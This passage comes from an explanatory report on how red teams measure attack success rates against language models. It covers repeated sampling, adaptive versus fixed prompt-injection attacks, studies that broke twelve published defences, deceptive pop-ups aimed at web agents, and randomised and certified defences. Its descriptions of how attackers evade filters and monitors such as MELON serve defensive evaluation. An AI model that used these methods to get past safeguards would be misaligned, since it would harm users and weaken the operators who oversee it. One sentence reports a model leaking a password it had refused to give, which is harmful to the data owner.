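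The answer can greatly change how many goals remain unbroken after further attempts. Suppose 10% of goals are unbroken after 1,000 attempts each, and the exponent at that point is 0.4. The table shows the share that would remain unbroken after more attempts if the exponent stays fixed, if it rises by 0.2 with each tenfold increase in attempts, or if the curve becomes exponential because about one in 10,000 attempts succeeds against even the safest goals.

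| Attempts per goal | Fixed exponent | Rising exponent | Exponential crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 4.0% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.6% | 0.6% | under 0.001% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.6% | 0.08% | practically zero |

At ten times the tested range, the three forecasts differ by only a few goals out of 159, which could be due to chance alone. At 1,000 times, they differ enormously in relative terms, but the difference would be hard to detect with 159 goals because each goal is 0.6% of the list. Telling the forecasts apart would take far more goals as well as more attempts.

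Biroli's forecasts did better than the alternatives in his own tests. He fitted each forecasting model to 100 variations per prompt and predicted the share of prompts that would survive 10,000. On two small Qwen models, his predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model. This is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but the method does not yet reduce the sampling needed. He sampled 300 responses to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 per prompt, three times as many as in the run he was predicting.

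His evidence is also narrow. The models have at most nine billion parameters, and most of the experiments added noise to a model's internal representation of the words rather than to the text. When people checked the responses that his main judge had flagged on one model, only 14% were harmful, though the forecasts held up with a stricter judge. Biroli excludes attacks that refine a string step by step, including the kind that Halder and colleagues used. The finite-list explanation seems more likely for random variations, because any finite list must eventually behave that way. It is still unclear whether it also explains the crossover that Halder and colleagues observed.

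The dispute has limited importance for a developer, because all three models predict that the ASR approaches 100% and differ only in how soon the attacker achieves the last goals. The exception is a goal with a *p* of exactly zero, perhaps because the model doesn't have the information, but no number of failed attempts can establish that *p* is zero.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. The test's own setup can break this assumption. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their early runs had used an identical request for all 100 attempts at each goal. The model's temperature was zero, which removes nearly all the randomness from its answers, so they had in effect recorded one attempt 100 times. They now recommend counting the distinct responses for each goal. A low count doesn't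 always mean the test is flawed, because a filter that blocks every attempt returns the same refusal each time.

The ASR also falls when only some of the attempts are repeats. Suppose one variation in 20 has a 20% chance of success each time the attacker sends it, and the others never work. A single attempt with a randomly chosen variation then has a 1% chance of success. An attacker who sends 100 different variations succeeds 63% of the time. Sending ten variations ten times each succeeds about 37% of the time, and sending one variation 100 times succeeds 5% of the time. "ASR@100" could describe any of these, so a report should state what changes between attempts.

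Outside a test, a model's provider can limit how fast a user sends requests, or ban an account after suspicious ones. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If each failure also carries a 5% chance of a ban, an attacker with one account has only a 17% chance of succeeding before losing it, but with ten accounts the chance rises to 84%. Bans therefore protect a system to the extent that new accounts are hard to get, and they don't protect a model whose weights anyone can download.

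In prompt injection, an attacker who plants instructions in an email usually gets one try at each victim, so ASR@1 is the relevant figure for an individual user, provided the test used attacks as good as the real one. Suppose the attacker sends a single email to 1,000 people who use the same assistant, and such emails succeed 1% of the time on average. The expected number of victims is ten, but the actual number depends on how success varies between emails. If every email has a 1% chance with every reader, about ten people will lose data. If one email in 100 always works and the rest never do, there is a 99% chance that nobody loses data and a 1% chance that all 1,000 people do. In the second case, an attacker who tested emails in private first would send only the kind that works.

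Attempts depart furthest from independence when the attacker learns from earlier ones. A best-of-N attack chooses each variation without using the earlier responses, whereas a person would notice which wording came closest to working and continue from there. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) compared random choice among a set of known jailbreaks with bandit algorithms, which learn from results which option to choose. After the researchers removed the 60 most effective jailbreaks, leaving only the ten worst, three of the learning methods still had an average ASR of about 50% over 15 models, compared with about 20% for random choice among the same ten.

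The tests of Anthropic's models suggest the same thing. The fixed disguises succeeded 0.17% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. An attacking model that used the responses to guide its search through rewordings succeeded 8.5% and 5.0% of the time, respectively. Each attempt by that attacker is a whole search with several messages, so extra tries explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it, because the successful searches usually needed only one or two rounds of rewording.

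Random resampling is a lower baseline for an attacker who learns from the responses. Such an attacker can always ignore the responses and resample at random, so the best learning strategy does at least as well with the same access and number of attempts. A badly designed strategy can do worse, for instance by repeating a single idea. An ASR@*k* from random variations estimates what persistence alone achieves, not the most a skilled attacker could achieve with the same *k* attempts. Willison (2026) made this point about a public challenge in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts had failed. He accepted that newer models are much harder to attack, but still advised against any deployment where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, since someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

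## Fixed attack sets compared with adaptive attackers

Many published attack success rates come from fixed attack sets, which are lists of attacks chosen in advance. The red team runs the list against the system and counts the successes, without changing the attacks in response to what it learns. A defence can stop almost every attack on such a list and still fail nearly every time against an attacker who studies the defence.

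### Degrees of adaptation

Suppose the bakery adds a filter that blocks any reply containing a weight in grams, and four people try to get past it. Ana copies scripts that worked on other companies' chatbots and sends them unchanged. Ben runs a standard attack program that generates hundreds of random variations of a request. Carla reads each response, notices which questions the chatbot cuts short, and uses that to rewrite her next message. Dev has found out how the filter works and asks for the recipe in cups.

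Only Carla and Dev are adaptive attackers. Ben is not, even though his program produces many new inputs, because it would send the same inputs whatever the filter did.

Testers also have to decide how much the attacker may know. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to language models. This matters because the bakery can change a leaked password in a minute, but if a former employee describes the grams filter on a forum, the bakery needs a new filter. Attackers can also work out a design by experiment or read about it in the paper that introduced it. Secrecy may delay them, but a test that depends on it measures how well the bakery has kept the secret rather than how good the filter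 is.

### How defences for image classifiers failed

Researchers who work on image classifiers, programs that label pictures, faced the same problem several years earlier. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photo by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The usual attack calculates a gradient, which shows how small changes to the pixels would affect the classifier's error, and uses it to adjust the pixels over hundreds of steps.

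In 2018, the machine learning conference ICLR accepted nine papers on defences whose creators argued that they would withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of the nine worked mainly by making the gradient useless to the attacker. Some added a step that has no proper gradient, some altered the image at random, and some ran so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrank to nothing or exploded. The standard attack then failed to find images that would fool the classifier, although such images still existed.

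Athalye and colleagues adapted the attack to each obstacle. They replaced a missing gradient with an approximation, averaged over the randomness, or rewrote the problem so the gradient stayed usable. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker. For four of the defences, the classifier's accuracy under attack fell to zero.

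One of the remaining two defences held up much better. It used adversarial training, in which developers keep generating new attacks against the classifier as it learns and train it to label them correctly. Its accuracy under attack was 47%, which is far from safe but shows that adaptive attacks don't weaken all defences equally.

Defences for image classifiers continued to fail in this way. Nasr and colleagues cite several papers, including one from 2020 by Tramèr and others, as evidence that variants of simple, known attacks regularly break defences published at top conferences. They think language model defences are tested less well than image classifiers were a decade ago, because many developers only rerun old prompts, and those who use an attack program rarely adjust it to the defence.

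### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, published attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. The defences took four approaches:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the text that the model receives, for example by repeating the user's request after any outside content.
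- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that look for attacks.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

The researchers also used four families of attack. Gradient attacks use the model's internals to choose replacement words. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for getting closer to success. In a search attack, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, guided by another model's scores and comments. The fourth family was human attacks, from an online competition that more than 500 people entered, with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work and checked the successes by hand.

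Seven of the defences can protect any model in AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark with simulated office tools. The table compares AgentDojo's standard fixed attack with the search attack on two of the four models tested. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario, and its success rate is the share of scenarios in which it found a working attack.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
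|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The other five defenses did no better. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker made the model do the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as for an undefended model.

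The GPT-5 Mini columns show how little a fixed attack can reveal about a defence. The attack failed every time even with no defence, so a developer would have seen the same 0% attack success rate with Spotlighting, PIGuard or neither.

The paper describes some defences as worse than its own table shows. It puts the success rate against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95%, which is about right for three of the models but not for GPT-5 Mini. It also concludes that these two defences add no robustness, although Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. It describes all the filters as substantially reducing the agent's ability to do ordinary tasks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still completed 72% of them with PromptGuard, compared with 74% without it. These differences don't show that the defences work. However, "above 90% for most" describes the best attack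 on a model on which attacks succeed more often, and the success rate can depend as much on the model as on the defence.

Human participants broke all 29 of the scenarios that both they and the search attempted, while the search broke 69% and the fixed attack broke none. For the participants, a scenario counted as broken if anyone broke it, and up to several hundred people tried each one, whereas the search ran once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search did, so a single run of the search performed about as well as one dedicated participant.

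Measured per submission, the competition's success rates were much lower, and the rate for GPT-5 protected by Protect AI was 0.0%. This seems inconsistent with the collective rate of 100%. It is probably because the competition's scoring also required the agent to finish the user's task, a requirement not applied in the paper's main figures, or because successes were rare enough to round to zero.

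Nasr and colleagues state that they wanted to find out whether each defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections. The training lowered the search's success rate only from 100% to 96%, but it raised the number of queries in a typical successful search from 14 to 37. The study counts both models as broken, though the extra queries would matter to an attacker who had to pay for each one or risked detection.

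The 12 defences also leave out systems such as CaMeL, which plan the agent's actions before it reads any outside content, so planted text can't add new actions. Nasr and colleagues skipped these systems because attacks would certainly fail in most of their scenarios, and they note that the systems suit only a limited range of tasks. Their results are strong evidence against relying on a model or filter to recognise every attack, but they don't show that all defences fail.

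### Adaptation and extra attempts

The search did better than the fixed attack partly because it learned from the agent's responses and partly because it had up to 800 tries, while the fixed attack was a single template. Repeated tries alone can raise a success rate a great deal, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from adapting.

The same study compared attacks on the defence MELON when the attacking model did and didn't have a description of how it works. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions both times. Without the description, the search for injections succeeded in 76% of scenarios on Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers added the description, the attacking model soon found injections that affected only the first run, and the success rate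 rose to 95%.

An earlier government test separates the two causes more clearly. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes attacks on an agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model resisted known attacks considerably better than the previous version, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from the US and UK governments then developed new attacks for this model using a random sample of tasks from one simulated workplace, and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments.

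Both figures are for single attempts, so the attacker did not benefit from repeated tries during the test. The red teamers must have made many attempts while developing the attacks, but they did so in advance and on other tasks, as a real attacker could.

CAISI separately measured the effect of repeating attacks. Across five harmful goals, such as sending a login code to a stranger or running a malicious program, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. This 23-point gain was smaller than the 70-point gain from designing attacks for the model in the other experiment, but the tasks differed, so the exact ratio means little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model tested, is also long out of date.

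*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tests newer models and includes a direct control. Its benchmark, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, has 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. In one, the defending model decides whether to accept a research paper, and the attacker writes the reply to the reviewers. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and sees all earlier responses, while the defender starts each round with no memory of the last.

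Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and target, in 945 contests. In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% of the time against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, the rates reached 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini, and were still rising. The increase is partly due to the study's design, because the researchers had revised their scenarios so that attacks could emerge over several rounds.

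In three of the scenarios, an attacker that could see its previous attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 contests. In the control, the same attacking models also had 15 attempts each but no record of them, and they won none of 36. Two of the 13 successes are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but a difference of 11 to zero is still very unlikely to be due to chance. So in these scenarios, nearly all of the attacker's success came from learning from earlier attempts. This may not hold elsewhere, since best-of-N attacks succeed through random variation alone. An attacking model with no memory may write much the same message every time and so gain little from trying again.

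The defender's memory also affects the attack success rate. In another experiment by Jain and colleagues, the attacker won 57% of contests when the defender started afresh each round and 31% when it could see the earlier rounds. An attacker who sends separate emails or opens new chats usually faces a defender without memory, so the higher rate is the relevant one for those attacks.

### Web agents and misleading pop-ups

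*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) shows that adaptation doesn't always explain a high success rate. The study tested how well defences protect web-browsing agents from ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a notice that the user's session has expired. A button in the pop-up leads to the attacker's page or downloads a file, and its destination is in the page's code but not on screen. An attack succeeds if the agent types into the attacker's login form, grants a permission or requests the file.

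The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten rounds to reword the pop-up or change its background. The researchers then ran each chosen page three more times, so a lucky success during the search did not count. The average success rate was about 92%, both for agents that saw only screenshots and for agents that also received a list of the page's buttons and links.

However, the fixed pop-ups had already succeeded about 78% of the time against the defences for screenshot agents and 81% against those for other agents. Most of the defences did almost nothing to stop them. Adapting the pop-ups mattered for the few defences that had seemed to work. Against SnapGuard, which mainly checks how visually complex the page is, the fixed pop-ups succeeded 16% of the time on one kind of agent and 24% on the other. The adapted pop-ups succeeded 81% and 78% of the time.

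The study also shows how much the results from a fixed set depend on who wrote it. On an older collection of pop-ups, which openly stated the malicious request, four defences had an attack success rate of zero for agents that could read the page's elements. On a new fixed set, which the researchers wrote to hide the attacks' purpose, the rates for the same four defences were 89%, 87%, 70% and 16%, even though no attacker had adapted to the defences.

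All the main tests used one small, openly available model, and the fixed pop-ups succeeded against the undefended agent about 90% of the time. A stronger agent might ignore many of these pop-ups, so the 92% figure is better evidence about the defences than about the web agents people use.

### GPT-Red and the defender's last move

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) introduces the strongest automated attacker described so far, a model trained to attack other models, mostly through prompt injection. OpenAI, which keeps the model internal, trained it alongside a group of defending models, rewarding GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them while still doing their tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find better attacks.

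The announcement gives two easily confused success rates for GPT-Red, one measured per scenario and the other per injection. On a copy of the scenarios from Gray Swan's prompt injection competition, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, and human red teamers broke it in 13%. Against the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.05% of GPT-Red's "direct prompt injections" succeeded.

The 84% is a share of scenarios and the 0.05% is a share of attempts, and the two figures come from different models and tasks, so the drop between them doesn't measure how much OpenAI's models improved. The 84% is still impressive because GPT-Red had not trained on those scenarios. It also reverses the 2025 result, in which people did better than an automated search, but the size of the reversal is hard to judge because the announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or hours for either side.

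The 0.05% figure needs more care because OpenAI trained the defender after the attacker. Once GPT-Red had finished training, OpenAI used it to generate attacks and trained GPT-5.6 on them. GPT-Red could still read GPT-5.6 Sol's responses and change its next attempt, but it had learned to attack earlier models. The result shows that the training worked against this attacker, even in environments that OpenAI had held back, but a real attacker can study the finished model and develop new attacks against it.

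In the auto mode comparison, 5.83% of Trajectory Labs's attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, over 100 times GPT-Red's rate of 0.05%. The tasks and set-up were different, so the difference doesn't measure the two attackers' relative skill. But it shows that the 0.05% rate applies to GPT-Red's attacks and not to prompt injection in general.

OpenAI's approach is still much more promising than training on a fixed list of attacks. It resembles the adversarial training that partly survived the attacks of 2018, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's general abilities did not suffer. It would be more informative to train a new version of GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 Sol and then measure its success rate without further training GPT-5.6 Sol in response.

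### What fixed sets are good for

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison concluded from the study of 12 defences that static example attacks are "an almost useless way to evaluate these defenses". That seems right for judging whether a defence will withstand a determined attacker. Developers also test for other reasons, and a fixed set works better for some of them.

The main advantage of a fixed attack set is that its results can be compared across tests. Suppose a bakery runs the same 100 attacks every time it updates its chatbot, and the number of successes jumps from 12 to 30. The attacks haven't changed, so the update has probably weakened something. Software developers call this a regression test. An adaptive attacker would take a different route each time, so the bakery would find it harder to tell whether the chatbot had become worse or the attacker had been lucky.

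Adaptive results also depend heavily on the attacker, as the contests run by Jain and colleagues show.

| Attacking model | Success against Claude Opus 4.6 | Success against GPT-5.4 | Success against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 looks about five times as safe when GPT-5.4 attacks it as when it attacks itself. GPT-5.4 may be worse at finding weaknesses, or it may refuse to write some attacks. Developers who each run an adaptive test with their own attacker therefore can't compare their results, but they could if they all ran the same fixed set of attacks.

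Fixed sets also take less work to run. The search in the 12-defence study could use up to 800 queries on a single scenario, and the human competition needed hundreds of people. The bakery can rerun its 100 attempts overnight after every change without hiring anyone.

Many real attackers, like Ana, probably copy something they found online. A fixed set of well-known attacks is a fair imitation of them, so a filter that stops those attacks has some value. Nasr and colleagues concede that the filters they broke are useful, though limited, because they can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. A fixed set does go out of date, however, as people start copying newer attacks.

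A fixed attack set can also show that a defence is inadequate, without an adaptive attacker, when the success rate is high. For example, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found that fixed pop-ups got past most web-agent defences nearly 90% of the time.

### What a fall in the rate shows

Low and falling rates are harder to interpret. Llama 3.3 70B's attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks fell from 35% to 5% after the training that produced MetaSecAlign. If the judge and settings stayed the same and the drop is too large to be chance, the new version resists those particular attacks better, but it may not resist others much better. The search attack still succeeded in 96% of scenarios after the training.

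A defense may do well on a fixed attack set because its developer trained it on those attacks. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested this with a detector called WARD, which had let their fixed pop-ups succeed about 90% of the time. After they trained it on the same pages, the success rate fell to zero, but the detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. When they replaced the malicious pop-ups with legitimate notices, it raised an alarm on 39% of pages for one kind of agent and 77% for the other, up from about 1% before the training.

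The success rate on a fixed attack set can fall by chance even when nobody changes the system. Teams often build these sets from attacks that have already worked, and some of those worked through luck. Jain and colleagues took the inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed them three times against the same model. The inputs succeeded in only 67% of trials, perhaps partly because the replay used a stricter criterion. If a developer replays such a set on a new version and 67% of the attacks succeed, that doesn't show that the update fixed a third of the problem. To show an improvement, the success rate has to be lower than it is when the same set is rerun on the old version.

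Replaying the same inputs against the other two models succeeded in 12% of trials. A set built by attacking one company's model will tend to make the others look safer, which can distort comparisons between developers. As in Gray Swan's rerun, attacks transferred better in one direction than the other. Attacks that had worked on GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had worked on Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

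To test whether a defence has improved protection beyond the fixed list of attacks, a team can run the same adaptive attacker against the system with and without the defence, allowing equal numbers of attempts. Jain and colleagues did this for a paragraph telling the model to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. Across six scenarios, the paragraph lowered the attacker's success rate from 41% to 26%, but the effect varied widely. In the scenario with the research paper, the attacker's wins fell from 13 of 45 contests to none. In a scenario where the model held an earlier user's password, the attacker won 18 of 45 with or without the paragraph.

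## Average-case and worst-case rates

A red team that tries several attacks on several goals can summarise its results as an average-case rate or a worst-case rate. The average-case rate is the average success rate across all the attacks and goals, and it describes an attacker who picks attacks without knowing which ones work. The worst-case rate is the success rate of the best attack available within a stated threat model, and it describes an attacker who does know. The two rates can rank the same defences in opposite orders.

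### Three summaries of one table

Suppose each row of the table is an attack, each column is a goal, and the red team makes one attempt per cell. There are at least three reasonable ways to turn the table into a percentage. The last column shows the result of each for the five scripts that the bakery's red team tried on 20 recipes.

| Summary | Calculation | Bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all cells | Successes divided by attempts | 12% |
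| Rate of the single best attack | The highest average of any row | 20% |
| Share of goals that fall to any attack | Columns with at least one success, divided by all columns | 30% |

The mean can never exceed the best attack's rate, which can never exceed the share of goals that fall to any attack.

Now suppose three attacks each obtain two of the 20 recipes, so the mean rate and the best attack's rate are both 10%. If all three obtain the same two recipes, the attacks together obtain 10% of the recipes. If each obtains a different two, they together obtain six, or 30%. A report that gives only the separate rates therefore doesn't show the combined rate, which lies somewhere between the highest separate rate and the sum of all three.

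Which success rate matters depends on the attacker. Someone who wants one method to post online needs the best single attack. If its success rate is close to 100%, it is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most or all of a set of harmful requests. Someone who wants an answer to one specific request, and will try every attack, needs only one that works on that request.

The mean is also easy to lower by accident. If the red team adds to the three attacks above seven outdated tricks that never work, the mean falls from 10% to 3%, even though the chatbot is as easy to attack as before. The other two summaries don't change, because adding an attack can't lower them.

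All three summaries still average over goals, but an attacker may also be able to choose the goal. Jain and colleagues ran contests between language models in which the overall success rates against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were similar, at 7.9% and 9.5%. The results were very different in a larger follow-up on single scenarios, with Opus 4.6 as the attacker.

| Scenario | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
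|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a stored password | 38 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Deciding whether to accept a research paper | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 47 of 60 |

In one of the password contests, Opus 4.6 refused a direct request for the password and later included it in an explanation. A company could use these results to give each task to the model that handles it best, which it could not have done from the overall rates.

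### A game between defender and attacker

A company chooses and deploys its defence first, so attackers can study it before deciding what to send. Suppose there are two types of attack, A and B, and the company has three defences to choose from. The table gives the success rate of each type of attack against each defence.

| Defence | Attack A | Attack B | Test mix of 95% A and 5% B | Attacker's best reply |
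|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 1% | 50% | 3.5% | 50% |
| D2 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| D3 | 50% | 1% | 47.6% | 50% |

On the test mix, D1 looks almost nine times as good as D2. But an attacker who finds out that the company uses D1 will send only B and succeed half the time. Against that attacker, D2 is the best of the three.

Even a careful developer can end up with D1. A new attack appears, the developer trains a filter to stop it, and most of the attacks available for testing the filter are versions of the same one. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), the new classifier in Claude Fable 5 blocks, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak technique that prompted US export controls. The remaining cases correspond to the 1% in D1's first column. Attackers who know about the classifier will look for a different attack that gets past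 it, like those in D1's second column.

The minimax rule is to pick the defence with the least bad worst result. Here that is D2, which limits the attacker to a 30% success rate. If the attacker had to commit first, the company could answer A with D1 and B with D3, and the attacker would succeed only 1% of the time. Moving second therefore raises the attacker's success rate by 29 percentage points. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this advantage disappears in any finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, provided that both sides can randomise their choices and the second mover sees only the first mover's probabilities, not the actual choice.

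In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. Heinrich von Stackelberg used the idea in 1934 to analyse a market where one firm fixes its output and a rival responds. The game suits security because one side's gain needn't equal the other's loss. For example, a thief may gain far less from a stolen recipe than the bakery loses. From 2007, Los Angeles airport used a program called ARMOR that solved such a game to randomise where police set up checkpoints and how dog teams patrolled the terminals. An attacker could learn the odds by watching for weeks, but still wouldn't know where the checkpoints would be on a particular day.

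### Randomised defences

Randomising also improves on D2. Suppose the company tosses a fair coin for each message, using D1 for heads and D3 for tails. Attacks A and B then each succeed (1% + 50%) ÷ 2 = 25.5% of the time. Even an attacker who knows the company chooses this way can do no better on a single try.

No other mixture of the three defences would do better against a replying attacker. An attacker who also tosses a coin, to choose between A and B, succeeds 25.5% of the time against D1 or D3 and 30% against D2, and so succeeds at least 25.5% of the time whichever defences the company uses. This 25.5% rate is the value of the game in von Neumann's sense.

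Most of the gain disappears when the attacker can try again. If each message gets a fresh toss and the outcomes are independent, an attacker who tries ten times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.745^10, or about 95%. Against D2, the corresponding probability is about 97%.

Randomising can even make things worse when an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose D2 always fails on the same 30% of goals, whichever attack it faces, and never fails on the rest, so ten tries against it achieve no more than one. Suppose also that attack B always works on a particular half of the goals when D1 is running. An attacker who sends B ten times will almost certainly meet D1 at least once, and so will achieve about half of all goals. The success rate against the coin toss therefore rises from 25.5% on one try to about 50% on ten, while the rate against D2 alone stays at 30%. An airport faces this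 problem much less, because police may arrest an attacker who is caught at a checkpoint, whereas most chatbot users can send another message.

Pinot and colleagues, in *Randomization Matters* (2020), proved that under mild conditions on the data, for any image classifier that doesn't randomise, there is a randomised one that does better against an attacker who responds to the defence. Their experiments also showed large gains over adversarial training. Dbouk and Shanbhag, in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), then showed that the usual way of testing randomised groups of classifiers overstated their robustness. Under an attack suited to them, they were more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained classifier. The two results are compatible because the theorem shows only that a better randomised classifier exists, and researchers may not have built it.

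### The best attack found is a lower bound

The worst-case rate is the highest success rate of any attack that the threat model allows. The success rate of the best attack found is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case rate. For example, if a red team finds an attack that succeeds 40% of the time, the worst-case rate is at least 40%. A failed attack doesn't provide an upper bound, because it only shows that this one attack has a low success rate.

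Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 shows how loose a lower bound can be. Gray Swan trained an attacking model called Shade on 40 coding scenarios with planted instructions, and gave it 200 attempts at each. It then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. The table gives the results with the models' extended thinking turned on but without prompt injection probes, a safeguard that checks outside content before the model acts on it.

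| Model | Earlier attacker, attempts | Earlier attacker, scenarios | Stronger attacker, attempts | Stronger attacker, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |

Opus 5 went from second best to worst. The earlier result came from 8,000 attempts per model, so a larger test with the same attacker would only have measured the 2.68% more precisely. The stronger attacker's rates are lower bounds too. Although this attacker broke every scenario for Opus 5, a better one might need fewer tries or succeed on almost every try.

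A measured rate is a lower bound on the worst-case rate only if the measurement is sound. A judge with many false positives can push the measured rate above the true worst case, and so can chance, especially when a red team reports the best of many attacks. Suppose a team tries 100 attacks on 20 goals each, and every attack has a true rate of 10%. The probability that at least one scores 30% or more by luck is about two-thirds. The team can avoid this selection bias by choosing the best attack on one set of goals and measuring its rate on another.

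### What would give an upper bound

Failed attacks give an upper bound if the red team has tried every possible attack. Suppose the bakery replaces its chatbot with a machine that has 200 buttons and always gives the same answer to the same button. A tester can press all 200 and see every answer. But a chatbot accepts more possible messages than anyone could send, so an upper bound needs an argument that also covers untried attacks.

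One such argument is a mathematical proof. Kumar and colleagues, in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), gave one for attacks that add text to a harmful request. In a simplified version, the attacker may add up to 20 words at the end:

1. A filter flags the plain request as harmful.
2. The attacker sends the same request followed by up to 20 extra words, chosen to confuse the filter.
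3. The system runs the filter on the whole message, then on the message without its last word, without its last two words, and so on up to 20.
4. One of these shortened messages is exactly the plain request, so the filter flags it and the system blocks the message.

The attack can therefore get past the filter only on requests the filter would have missed anyway. If the filter misses 4% of plain harmful requests, this kind of attack can get past it on at most 4% of those requests, whatever words the attacker adds.

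The proof doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request or wraps it in a story, and most of the jailbreaks described so far do one or the other. The method can also block harmless messages more often, since it rejects a message if any shortened version looks harmful.

Proofs for image classifiers have similar limits. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter classified many noisy copies of an image and took the most common label. They proved that sufficiently small changes to the pixels could not alter the result. With a strict limit on the size of the change, they could guarantee a correct label for 49% of images in a standard test. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, such as a sticker over part of the picture.

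The other approach is to restrict what the system can do. If the bakery never gives its chatbot the recipes, no message can extract them. If an agent has no way to send email or reach the internet, no planted instruction can make it forward the inbox. CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan in advance, applies a less strict version of this. These restrictions work even against attacks that nobody has thought of, because they don't depend on the model recognising an attack.

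Restrictions on an agent's actions also depend on assumptions. The software that enforces a restriction has to work, and the designers have to think of every route to the harm. An agent that can't send email might still leak a password by requesting a web address that contains it. The permitted actions also have to be harmless in whatever environment the attacker has prepared. In Rehberger's attack on Claude Code, the agent wrote a reasonable program that set off code hidden in the same folder. A restriction gives an upper bound only for the harm it rules out; an agent without email, for example, can still write a misleading summary.

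### Arguments for the average and for the worst case

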